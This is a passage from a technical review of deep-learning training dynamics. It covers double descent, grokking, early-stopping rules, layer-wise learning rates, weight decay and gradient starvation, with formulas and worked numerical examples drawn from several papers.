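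Test error peaked when m was close to n, the total number of examples, as it does with ordinary data. A second peak appeared when m was close to n₁, the number of examples in the group with larger inputs. At that size the model has just enough units to fit the larger-input group, and the other group's inputs are too small to influence the solution much. With more groups whose inputs differ widely in size, each group can add a peak. Four groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples produced peaks near 50, 150, 350 and 600 units. The extra peak also appeared with mixtures of rescaled and original images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, labelled by a linear rule.

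Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob solved for the final output weights at each model size, so these peaks don't show how test error changes during training. Gradient descent would probably fit the group with larger inputs first, so mixed data might also produce several peaks in test error over time. That would depend on whether the model overfits the first group before it has learned from the second, which their theory doesn't cover.

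### Matching the learning speeds

If test error has a bump because features reach their best weights at different times, giving each feature a suitable learning rate should remove it. In Heckel and Yilmaz's linear regression, a feature's contribution to the excess risk is lowest when its unlearned share, (1 − η_i s_i²)^t, has fallen to a value set by the noise and the feature's importance. Choosing one stopping step T for all the features and solving for the learning rates gives

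η_i = (1/s_i²) · [1 − ((σ²/n) / (s_i²(θ_i*)² + σ²/n))^(1/T)]

Each feature's learning rate does not affect the depth of its minimum, so bringing all the minima to step T gives the lowest excess risk that any combination of learning rates and stopping time can achieve in this formula.

In the earlier example with two equally valuable features, setting T = 23 leaves the strong feature's learning rate at 0.05 and raises the weak feature's to about 2.2. The lowest excess risk falls from 1.69, reached after more than a thousand steps, to 1.38, reached after 23 steps.

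After step 23, the excess risk climbs to 2, the same final value as before, because the learning rates affect the path of training but not its endpoint. Matching the speeds replaces the double descent with an ordinary U-shaped curve. The second fall disappears because nothing useful remains to be learned late, which makes early stopping more important.

The formula requires the true weights and the noise variance, which are unknown in practice, and in a neural network changing one weight's learning rate affects the other weights. Heckel and Yilmaz therefore changed the learning rates of whole layers. In their two-layer network, trained on noiseless labels, they cut the output layer's learning rate from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ and left the hidden layer's unchanged. This removed the bump and reduced the lowest test error. Starting with smaller weights in the hidden layer also removed the bump, which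 makes sense because smaller hidden activations produce smaller gradients for the output layer.

Heckel and Yilmaz's experiment on a five-layer convolutional network is the most informative, because they used a measurement to choose which layer to slow down. They calculated how strongly each weight affected the outputs at the start of training, and found that the directions with the strongest effect belonged mostly to the final layer. The theory therefore predicted that this layer would learn fastest. When they reduced its learning rate, double descent on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise disappeared and the best checkpoint improved. In a ResNet18 on the same data, slowing the later half of the layers also removed double descent. They show these results as curves and call the improvement significant, but don't quantify it.

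*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* lists layer-wise learning rates among the useful methods from research on double descent. They can help whether or not a network would otherwise show double descent, because badly matched learning speeds across layers can also raise the minimum of an ordinary U-shaped test error curve.

### Removing slow features or finishing the last layer

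Stephenson and Lee tried removing the slow features altogether. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they explain, and discarded the smallest ones. An image has 3,072 components. As they kept fewer, the double descent in a ResNet18 became weaker, and with only the largest 100 it vanished. Those 100 accounted for 90% of the variance and mostly described large-scale patterns. The network could still fit the training images, but its test accuracy dropped significantly, again shown only as a curve. (The text gives the label noise in this experiment as 10% and the figure caption as 20%.)

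The theory predicts the loss of accuracy if the discarded components were informative. But the loss may also have occurred because Stephenson and Lee left the test images unaltered, so the networks were trained on blurred pictures and tested on sharp ones. Also, small components of the pixels are not necessarily the features that a ResNet learns slowly.

The linear model predicts that removing the slow, noise-free directions should eliminate only the second fall in test error. The rise before it should remain, because the strong directions still fit the noise. If the rise also disappears, the removed directions must have contributed to it, perhaps by helping the network memorise individual images.

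In their other intervention, Stephenson and Lee trained a ResNet18 as usual, without changing the data, then replaced its final layer with weights calculated from the previous layer's activity. In principle, the final layer would reach these weights if it were trained to convergence with the earlier layers fixed. Cross-entropy has no exact formula for these weights, so Stephenson and Lee used an approximation that turns the calculation into linear regression. With ten classes, the target is 9 for the recorded class and −1 for each of the others.

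Double descent disappeared at every level of label noise tested, from 0 to 40%. The network with the calculated layer also had a lower test error than the ordinary one when there was label noise, and did equally well without it. Unlike removing features, this change did not reduce accuracy.

Both versions had the same earlier layers, so at the peak of the test error those layers already contained enough information for better predictions, and the ordinary final layer was using it badly. But the new final layer was also fitted with squared error instead of cross-entropy. A standard ResNet18 passes 512 numbers to its final layer, and there are 50,000 training images. Regression on so few inputs tends to average out scattered wrong labels unless the earlier layers have already separated the mislabelled images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of loss rather than from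 reaching the end of training sooner.

### Tuned weight decay

Regularisation can also remove double descent, but the best theory concerns the number of examples and the size of the model instead of training time. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, analysed linear regression with a penalty of λ‖θ‖² added to the summed squared error. If the features are independent with variance 1, the best penalty is

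λ* = dσ² / ‖θ*‖²

With 500 features, a noise variance of 0.25 and true weights of length 1, λ* is 125 for any number of examples. The expected test error at this setting is

σ² + E[Σ σ² / (γ_i² + λ*)]

where the γ_i are the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the training data varies in each direction. Adding an example can increase these values but never reduce them, so every term stays the same or shrinks. More data therefore never hurts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size, using models that see a random projection of the inputs. In that case the best penalty changes with the size, partly because whatever a small model cannot see acts as extra noise.

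In five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, test error rose and then fell again as width increased when there was little or no weight decay. With the best weight decay for each width, test error mostly fell as the networks got wider. No single value was best for all widths, so this remedy requires tuning.

A single penalty can fail to stop test error from rising with more data when noise affects some directions more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a task with one clean feature and one very noisy feature, in which the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two, even with the best penalty for each number of examples. The noisy feature needs a large penalty and the clean one needs a small penalty, but the same penalty applies to both.

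As with training time, no single strength of weight decay is best for both features. In the two-feature example, weight decay of strength λ shrinks each final weight to s_i²/(s_i² + λ) of its unpenalised value. The best λ is 0.44 for the strong feature and 0.01 for the weak one. The best shared value, about 0.01, gives a final excess risk of 1.67, slightly below the 1.69 from the best stopping time with a shared learning rate but well above the 1.38 from matched learning speeds.

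A test error curve can therefore lack double descent even when the weight decay is poorly chosen. In the ResNet18 experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, a medium amount of weight decay removed the second fall in test error but left the rise before it. They attribute this to slow features needing large weights, which weight decay penalises.

Rescaling the features of a linear model to equal variance solves both problems. The model then learns all the features at the same speed, so one stopping time can suit them all if they are equally important, and the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues holds again. An ordinary penalty on the rescaled weights is equivalent to penalising the average squared output of the original model, as spectral decoupling does. Estimating the variances requires no labels.

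### Are different learning speeds the cause?

Heckel and Yilmaz removed the bump by changing the learning rates while keeping the data, labels and network the same, so those three do not make it unavoidable. Their experiments show that the training dynamics matter, and the successful prediction about the five-layer network makes unequal learning speeds a good candidate for the reason.

Changing the learning rates of individual layers doesn't completely isolate the effect of unequal learning speeds. In the underparameterised linear model, changing the learning rates doesn't change the final weights. But a large network has many sets of weights that fit its training data, and different learning rates can lead to different ones. Slowing the final layer may also delay the memorising of wrong labels, in which case the effective-complexity hypothesis predicts a later peak. The absence of a peak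 is therefore evidence against that hypothesis only if the altered network has also fitted its training set.

The two sets of experiments also disagree about which part of the network is slow. Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent by slowing the final layer, which they believe learns too fast and overfits while the earlier layers are still improving. Stephenson and Lee removed it by taking the final layer straight to its end point, arguing that the earlier layers settle quickly and the final one takes too long. Both changes reduce the mismatch between layers, but Heckel and Yilmaz's account implies that the second fall comes from better internal features, while Stephenson and Lee's implies that it comes from better use of existing features. Chou and colleagues found faults in both the features and their use.

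Unequal learning speeds are not sufficient for double descent either. The same ResNet18 that shows double descent with 5% label noise shows none with clean labels, although its layers presumably still learn at different speeds. In these image experiments, double descent requires label noise, a network large enough to fit that noise, and something useful that the network learns late. Removing any one of these can remove the double descent, so a remedy that works shows that the effect depends on the condition it removed, not that this condition is the only cause. One also can't distinguish a slow feature from a starved one by changing the learning rate, since a higher rate would speed up both.

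Varying the ratio between the learning rates of two groups of layers in small steps would be a more decisive test than switching the effect off. The experimenter could look for a threshold like the minimum ratio that Olmin and Lindsten derived for linear models. If unequal speeds are responsible, changing only the fast group's rate should mainly move the first minimum, and changing only the slow group's rate should mainly move the second fall. If the effective-complexity hypothesis is right, the peak should instead move with the point at which the network fits its training set, whichever group's rate is changed.

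## When does it pay to stop training early?

Stopping early helps when a model has learned most of what is useful but has not yet fitted much of the noise. This is easiest to see in a linear model trained with squared error, where stopping early has nearly the same effect as penalising large weights.

### Early stopping as a penalty on the weights

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights learns strong features first, so a model stopped early uses them almost fully and hardly uses the weak ones. Ridge regression treats features in much the same way. It gives the same final weights as training to convergence with weight decay λ. For a feature of strength s, the two methods keep the following shares of the weight that unlimited training without a penalty would produce:

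early stopping: 1 − (1 − ηs²)^t, or about 1 − e^(−ηts²)

ridge regression: s²/(s² + λ)

Both shares are close to one for strong features and close to zero for weak ones. With λ = 1/(ηt), the change from one to the other happens at about the same strength. In the earlier two-feature example, with strengths of 1 and 0.15 and a learning rate of 0.05, the shares are:

| Step | Matching λ | Strong feature, stopped | Strong feature, ridge | Weak feature, stopped | Weak feature, ridge |
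|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 100% | 91% | 20% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 100% | 98% | 68% | 53% |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that if the steps are very small and λ = 1/(ηt), the expected squared error of the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge regression. This holds at every stopping time and for any training inputs. The proof compares the methods one direction at a time. Early stopping never leaves a larger share of the weight unlearned than ridge does, so its bias is no larger. It learns at most 1.30 times the share that ridge learns, so its variance is at most 1.30², or 1.69, times as large.

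For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove the bound only on average over true weights that point in random directions. Averaged the same way, the error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times the error with the best ridge penalty. The gap can be much smaller, and was 0.4% in their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) gives tighter versions of both bounds, 1.54 and 1.035, for gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

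According to *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), a well-chosen ridge penalty can come close to the best achievable accuracy in settings where early stopping cannot, even with the best stopping time.

Early stopping and ridge regression can also produce differently shaped error curves. In the two-feature example, the excess risk under early stopping rises from 2.82 at step 27 to 2.88 at step 60. At the matching ridge penalties, 0.74 and 0.33, it falls from 2.86 to 2.68, and it keeps falling until λ is about 0.01. Ridge regression has no double descent here because it fits each feature more gradually, so the strong feature overfits over a wider range, in which the weak feature also improves. Gradually lowering the penalty and training to convergence each time would therefore find the best setting, whereas someone watching a single training run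 might stop at the first minimum.

### When the weights never settle

Stopping early matters more under cross-entropy. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, its weights keep growing without limit as training continues. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared stopped and converged classifiers in this situation in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*.

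They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with finite total variance, and that the labels are drawn from a logistic model with fixed true weights. The signal is limited, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. But the inputs have at least as many independent directions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every training label, including those the best classifier would get wrong. Gradient descent starts from zero and uses a small, constant learning rate.

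Under these assumptions, there is always a stopping time at which the excess logistic risk (the expected cross-entropy on new examples minus its lowest possible value) goes to zero as the number of training examples grows, and the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones. If training never stops, the logistic risk goes to infinity, because some new examples always fall on the wrong side of the boundary and the probabilities assigned to their correct labels approach zero as the weights grow.

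Cross-entropy may exaggerate the damage, since growing weights don't change which class the classifier picks, so Wu and colleagues also studied the share of wrong answers. In problems where only a few directions matter and the total number of directions exceeds the number of training examples, n, by a factor of about log n, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate at least a constant times 1/√(log n) above the best possible rate. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, if the true weights and the total variance stay bounded, the excess error falls at least about as fast as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so sixteen times as many examples are enough to halve this upper bound.

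The theorem covers one class of problems, and in some other high-dimensional problems the converged classifier predicts well. The theorem also doesn't provide a usable stopping rule. In one version, training should stop when the training loss first falls to the loss of the true weights, but nobody knows that loss in practice.

Early stopping matches an L2 penalty less closely here than under squared error. Wu and colleagues show that, for a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 1/(ηt), the stopped and penalised weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other, and the stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one.

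### Wrong labels in the validation set

Some theory also favours early stopping for neural networks trained with wrong labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, cite a 2020 proof by Li and colleagues that early stopping works for networks with one hidden layer when the data meets certain clustering assumptions. Validation labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, so they contain the same kind of mistakes.

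Toner and Storkey show that this need not matter. Suppose there are ten classes and a share ν of the labels has moved to another class, each wrong class being equally likely. Then

error on noisy labels = ν + (1 − 10ν/9) × error on clean labels

At ν = 0.2, a clean error of 5% becomes a noisy error of 23.9%, and 10% becomes 27.8%. As long as ν is below 0.9, the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. This argument assumes a very large validation set. The noise shrinks the differences between checkpoints, so random variation could hide them in a small set. The theory gives no such guarantee for less uniform kinds of noise, but Toner and Storkey report that choosing the checkpoint by noisy error worked well there too, with six loss functions designed to resist label noise.

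The formula also casts doubt on the claim in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) that double descent appears only if the validation labels are noisy as well as the training labels. With uniform noise and a large validation set, the noisy and clean error rates rise and fall together, so either both show double descent or neither does. The claim could hold only for some other measure, such as the loss, or for other kinds of noise. The paper also reports that a high learning rate can hide double descent without removing it, because the error changes too quickly for the measurements to capture.

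### What a patience rule misses

Practitioners usually use a patience rule to decide when to stop. They check validation accuracy or loss after each epoch, end training once it has not improved for a set number of epochs (the patience), and go back to the best saved checkpoint.

In the two-feature example, the excess risk reaches its first minimum at step 27 and does not fall below that value until about step 92. With a check after every step, a patience of 60 steps would end training at an excess risk of 2.82, even though 60 is more than twice the number of steps taken to reach the minimum. A patience of 70 would let training continue to the second minimum, 1.69. In a real run the validation curve also fluctuates, and one unusually low measurement near the first minimum makes it harder for later checkpoints to count as an improvement.

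An early-stopping rule would need far more patience to allow for grokking. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the validation loss rose for about a thousand times as long as the training before the rise. A rule based on that loss would have needed at least that much patience, and more for the loss to return to its early minimum.

Patience cannot be set reliably from an earlier run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. The jump in accuracy came anywhere between epoch 320 and epoch 760, depending on the random seed. Other runs were paired by seed and differed only in the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which rounding errors build up. Changing the thread count altered whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 cases, though the overall success rate did not detectably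 change.

Patience rules can also end training too soon when there is no double descent. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) tested a five-epoch rule on a task in which only some of the positive examples have labels. The rule gave 60.4% accuracy on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% at the best possible stopping point. On handwritten digits, which the network learned quickly, the gap was only 0.4 percentage points. This task is unusual because the validation data is also only partly labelled, so the loss is a poor guide to accuracy. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared early stopping with a fixed 300 epochs in models that predict patient survival. Early stopping generally lowered performance, although one of the two neural networks improved slightly on one measure.

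The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) concludes that early stopping is useful mostly on small data sets, because the validation error of large networks can fall more than once. However, a second descent is most likely on small data sets with noisy labels. The amount of noise is a better guide to when early stopping helps than the size of the data set. Stephenson and Lee found that simple stopping rules fail only at intermediate noise levels, where the second descent goes lower than the first.

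If computing time allows, it is safer to train for a fixed long period, save checkpoints and choose the best one at the end. This finds any better minimum within the period, but not one that would have come later. Another option is to match the layers' learning speeds, as Heckel and Yilmaz did. If this removes the double descent, a patience rule can no longer stop at the wrong minimum.

### Stopping without a validation set

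Holding out validation examples leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data is scarce. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposed a rule that needs only the training data. On a small breast-cancer data set, it let a classifier train on all 200 examples instead of 140. The extra data gave a lower test loss than any stopping time could achieve with 60 examples held out, even though the rule did not stop at the best moment. When the rule's assumptions fail, it can stop training too soon and leave the model underfitted.

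Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, calculate the stopping time before training begins. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a linear model it gives a bound that holds with high probability:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2C‖θ‖/√n + constant

The loss is the average absolute error, and C is a limit on the size of the inputs. During training, the first term falls and the second grows with the weights. In a linear model, the training data determines the whole path of gradient descent, so one can compute when the sum first stops falling. That time is roughly the logarithm of a signal-to-noise ratio divided by the learning speed of the strongest direction.

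Hoang and colleagues applied the rule to the final layer of a small network that distinguishes handwritten threes from fives, after training the earlier layers and freezing them. The rule gave step 342, close to the best stopping point on the test set, step 356. Stopping early made little difference, since the test loss was 0.1166 at both steps and 0.1172 without early stopping. The rule fails when there are more weights than examples, because the bound then starts to rise almost immediately.

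This rule can miss a second descent because it finds only the first minimum of the bound. Hoang and colleagues suggest deciding whether to stop early by comparing that minimum with the bound's value at the end of training, which they can also calculate. They expect double descent mainly in models with more weights than examples, but it also occurs in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression, which has far fewer weights than examples.

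Even there, the comparison could give the wrong answer, because a slow feature needs a large weight. In the two-feature example, learning the weak feature makes the weight vector much longer, which also increases the second term of the bound, even while the true test error is falling.

### Rare features and rare groups

Early stopping cannot relieve gradient starvation. Stopping while the residuals are still large discards gradient that could have taught the network the starved features. This affects rare features most, because the network has learned them least by then. The bound by Tachet des Combes and colleagues allows less confidence in a rare feature the earlier training stops.

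Training longer helps only if the network learns the rare feature in the extra time. If it memorises the rare examples instead, as in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, more training may not help.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that accuracy on the worst group peaked early in training and then declined when the loss gave extra weight to rare classes or groups, and also under group DRO. Accuracy was more stable when examples from the larger groups were discarded until all groups were the same size. Some networks eventually classified every training example from the worst group correctly but did much worse on test examples from that group, so they had memorised at least some of the training examples. Extra weight may therefore help mainly until the network has memorised the few rare examples it has. These results come from methods designed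 to help rare groups, so they don't show what happens in ordinary training.

The choice of validation measure may matter more than the patience. If blond men are as rare in the CelebA validation set as in the training set, increasing accuracy on them from 40% to 80% would raise average accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points, which a patience rule could easily miss. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) instead chose the stopping point by validation accuracy on the worst group, and reports that this improved results, especially for that group. This requires group labels for the validation examples.

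### Stopping too late

Stopping early helps when test accuracy collapses late in training. Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer network with squared error on 1,000 handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Adding weight decay of 0.01 reduced the collapse to a slight dip. They also saw a late collapse in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

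Prakash and Martin looked for warning signs in the weights. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the matrix should then look random. They call an unusually large eigenvalue that remains after shuffling a correlation trap. It can appear when the average entry has moved far from zero. In the network trained on digits, neither hidden layer had any traps when accuracy peaked, but by the end the first had 7.5 on average and the second had one. One large trap was present just before the final collapse, so counting traps might provide a stopping rule that needs no data. However, a trap is not enough to show that a collapse is coming, because the network with weight decay also developed two in the first layer and one in the second, and its accuracy barely fell.

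Other late failures come from rounding errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once an example's margin exceeds about 16.6, the computer rounds its cross-entropy loss to zero. It also rounds away the gradient for the correct class, but not the tiny gradients for the wrong classes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains how this can cause a sudden failure with Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average shrinks while the gradients are close to zero, so when a larger gradient returns, Adam takes a very large step. In one run without weight decay, test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%. When the loss was computed more accurately, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85% instead. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) likewise attributes spikes in the loss to low numerical precision. These rounding errors cannot explain the collapse on handwritten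 digits, because Prakash and Martin used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, traced several failures to a single training step. They trained small transformers on modular addition, using Muon for the hidden layers and AdamW, a version of Adam, for the rest. Muon's steps stay about the same size even when the gradient is tiny. All nine settings with Muon lost test accuracy after grokking, as did four of the seven AdamW-only settings that grokked. Unlike in Prakash and Martin's experiments, training accuracy often fell too, and the networks could recover. One network's test accuracy fell to 17% but finished at 100%.

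For five of these failures, Janati and colleagues combined the final layer from just before the damaging step with the earlier layers from just after it. These hybrids still had 91–100% test accuracy, so the damage was in the final layer. Fitting a new final layer to only the training examples restored failed networks to at least 98% test accuracy, which shows that the earlier layers still held the learned information but the original final layer no longer used it correctly.

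When Janati and colleagues corrected the rounding errors from step 6,000 onwards, none of five networks failed in this way by step 100,000, whereas all five uncorrected ones did. Updates to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, can also cause the failure. They did so in another four networks, which rescaled their internal activity with a normalisation layer, even though the loss was accurate.

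As one remedy, Janati and colleagues stopped training the embeddings and the final layer once the network had generalised, but continued to train the hidden layers. In five such runs, test accuracy was at least 95% at all 4,519 checks. Saving the best checkpoint is simpler and protects against every kind of late collapse, as long as someone continues to measure validation accuracy.

Stronger weight decay protects less reliably. In Ootani's experiments, as weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that too little weight decay leaves a network memorising and too much makes it collapse.

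### Do these curves matter in ordinary training?

Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that practitioners need to worry about grokking or double descent. Grokking appears mostly on small mathematical data sets and becomes less extreme with more data. On other kinds of data, researchers have typically produced it by making the initial weights much larger, as Prakash and Martin did with handwritten digits. When Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote, attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. They still think both phenomena are worth studying to test broader theories, but not as practical problems to solve.

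*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gives this view some theoretical support by proving that ridge regression trained by gradient descent can fit its training data early, generalise badly for a long time and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. Suitable training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. The paper concludes that grokking results from specific training conditions and that avoiding it requires no new architecture or learning algorithm.

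The case against practical relevance has weaknesses. Its evidence on double descent mostly concerns model size, not training time. People who stop training when validation accuracy levels off will rarely see a late improvement, even where one was possible. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves mention that grokking raises this concern about early stopping. The particle-physics experiment on jets also showed double descent without deliberately corrupted labels.

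A more common problem may be that validation accuracy levels off while something else is still improving. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite studies in which resistance to adversarial changes, or accuracy on data unlike the training set, kept rising after ordinary validation performance had stopped improving. Both can happen without a second descent in the validation curve, so a patience rule based on that curve would end training too soon for anyone who cares about either.

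Delayed generalisation is unlikely when a language model is trained on each text only once. Every batch is new to the model, so its training loss, measured before the update, estimates its loss on unseen text, and the two cannot differ much. Repeating the same texts many times, or fine-tuning a large model for many epochs on a small data set, makes a large gap possible because the model can memorise the texts.

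Language models sometimes improve suddenly during training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* cites induction heads, components that continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pattern. They form abruptly in models from two layers to more than 70 billion weights. But when a model learns such an ability from text it has not seen before, its training and test losses fall together, so this is sudden learning rather than delayed generalisation.

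## Does slow or starved feature learning explain grokking?

An explanation of grokking based on slow features must account for why the network did not learn the general feature earlier, and what still drives it to learn that feature when nearly every residual is small.

### Three patterns learned at different speeds

To support their claim that grokking and double descent are the same process, Davies and colleagues built a simple model that leaves out weights and gradients. It describes a network as a set of patterns, meaning different ways of classifying examples, and tracks the share of training examples that each pattern gets right. For pattern i, this share follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

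p_i(t) = c_i / (1 + e^(−a_i(t − b_i)))

The ceiling c_i is the largest share the pattern ever reaches, a_i sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b_i is the step at which it is halfway up. The network classifies a training example correctly if at least one pattern does. The patterns succeed independently of each other, so

training accuracy = 1 − Π (1 − p_i(t))

On new examples, some patterns work better than others. Each has a generalisation score g_i between 0 and 1, and when several patterns cover the same example, the model averages their scores:

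test accuracy = Σ_A P_A(t) G(A)

The sum runs over all sets A of patterns. P_A is the probability that exactly the patterns in A succeed. G(A) is the average score of the patterns in A, unless A contains the "preferred" pattern, in which case G(A) is that pattern's score.

Three patterns are enough to produce both double descent and grokking. The network first learns a heuristic that generalises well, then soon after a memorising pattern that generalises badly, and more slowly a preferred pattern that generalises well. Davies and colleagues turn double descent into grokking by changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and the slow pattern. The table shows this with scores of 0.9, 0 and 1 for the three patterns, values chosen here for illustration. The memorising pattern always reaches a ceiling of 1, so training accuracy is 100% from the second stage on.

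| | Double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the heuristic | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ceiling of the slow pattern | 0.6 | 1 |
| Test accuracy after the heuristic | 72% | 9% |
| Test accuracy after memorising | 36% | 4.5% |
| Test accuracy after the slow pattern | 74% | 100% |

In the first column, the heuristic generalises well early on, memorisation then makes generalisation worse, and the slow pattern later restores it. In the second column, the heuristic achieves so little early on that memorisation causes no visible drop, and only the late rise can be seen.

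### Division modulo 97

Davies and colleagues looked for the three patterns in small transformers trained on division modulo 97, the task from the original grokking work. They found that the network quickly learns one heuristic, that zero divided by anything is zero. This rule covers 96 of the 9,312 equations, about 1%, so it can raise test accuracy only from chance, about 1%, to about 2%.

Memorising then pushes accuracy on the held-out equations below chance. For any dividend except zero, each non-zero answer occurs exactly once in the table, so an answer that the network has seen with a particular dividend is always wrong for the held-out equations with that dividend. A network that favours familiar answers therefore does worse than one that guesses at random.

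Davies and colleagues also varied the width of the network. Among networks trained for 400,000 steps, test loss fell with width, rose sharply near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy rose only in networks well above that width. They call this model-wise grokking, and had predicted it because they expected patterns to appear in a similar order as a network grows and as it trains. But the effective-complexity hypothesis also treats longer training like a bigger model, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

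### What the pattern model assumes

The late rise to 100% depends on the preference for the slow pattern. Without that preference, the model would average the scores of all three patterns, and final test accuracy in the grokking column would be 51%. Davies and colleagues attribute the preference to the network's inductive biases, meaning its general tendency to favour some solutions over others, but they do not derive it from gradient descent.

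The sigmoid curves are assumptions too. The slow pattern follows the same curve whether or not the network has already memorised its training set, so the model includes slow learning but not starvation. It therefore cannot explain what drives learning of the slow pattern once training accuracy has reached 100%.

Weight decay is another difficulty. In the double descent experiments it can keep a network from learning slow features, but in the original grokking experiments it helped the network generalise. Davies and colleagues suggest that in grokking it hinders memorisation and so helps the network reach the better solution sooner. This is plausible, but their equations don't include this effect.

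### A core feature and many nuisance features

The model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) fills in much of what the pattern model leaves out, because its curves follow from gradient descent. Each label y is +1 or −1. The first input is εy, a core feature that always reveals the label but is weak when ε is small. The other d inputs, z, are nuisance features drawn at random with variance 1, independently of the label.

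The output is

ŷ = uv · εy + w·z = θy + w·z, with θ = εuv

The model multiplies the core feature by two trained numbers, u and v, to imitate a two-layer network. The core weight θ is the core feature's total contribution to the output, and w contains the d nuisance weights. Training minimises half the average squared error plus the weight-decay penalty (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²). Setting θ = 1 and w = 0 solves the task perfectly.

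Let h be the average of y(y − ŷ) over the training examples, which measures how much of the labels the model has yet to fit. If u and v start equal, and τ = ηt is time in units of 1/η steps, very small steps give

dθ/dτ = 2θ(εh − λ)

The core weight θ grows slowly because the feature is weak, which makes the factor ε small, and because h shrinks as the nuisance features fit the labels. The equation for the nuisance weights has no factor of ε, so they adjust much faster than θ.

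At any moment, the core feature accounts for θy and leaves (1 − θ)y for the nuisance features to fit. Let q be the share of the variation in the labels that the nuisance features cannot fit, however good their weights. Once they have settled, h = q(1 − θ), and the equation becomes

dθ/dτ = 2θ[εq(1 − θ) − λ]

Everything now depends on q. With d random features and n examples, regression fits about d/n of the variation in labels that are unrelated to the features, so q is about 1 − d/n when d is below n. The core weight then follows an S-shaped curve on a time scale of about 1/(εq). It ends at

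θ* = 1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. If d is larger than n and there is no weight decay, the nuisance features fit every label exactly, and q is zero. No error remains to drive the core weight, which stays close to its starting value. If that value is small, test accuracy stays near chance.

### A worked case

With n = 400 examples, d = 360 nuisance features and a core feature of strength ε = 0.01, q is about 0.1. The nuisance features explain 90% of the variation in the training labels, which is enough to classify nearly all the examples correctly. On the training set, the output multiplied by the label averages about 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so only about one example in 740 is misclassified.

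On new data, the nuisance features are useless. The output multiplied by the label is θ plus random noise with standard deviation ‖w‖, and test accuracy is the probability that this sum is positive:

test accuracy = Φ(θ/‖w‖)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the nuisance weights settle, ‖w‖ is about (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)), which here is 3(1 − θ). If the core weight starts at 0.1 and there is no weight decay, the formulas give this course:

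| Time τ | Core weight | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| soon after the start | 0.10 | 51% |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1,900 | 0.83 | 95% |
| end | 1.00 | 100% |

At a learning rate of 0.5, 1,900 units are 3,800 steps. Test accuracy lags behind the core weight because even a half-learned core feature has to compete with large nuisance weights.

This model separates slow learning from starvation. Without the nuisance features, q would be 1, and the core weight would reach 0.83 after about 190 units instead of 1,900. The core feature would still be learned slowly because it is weak, but starvation makes learning it take ten times as long. Starvation occurs here even under squared error because the core and nuisance features are correlated by chance in the training set.

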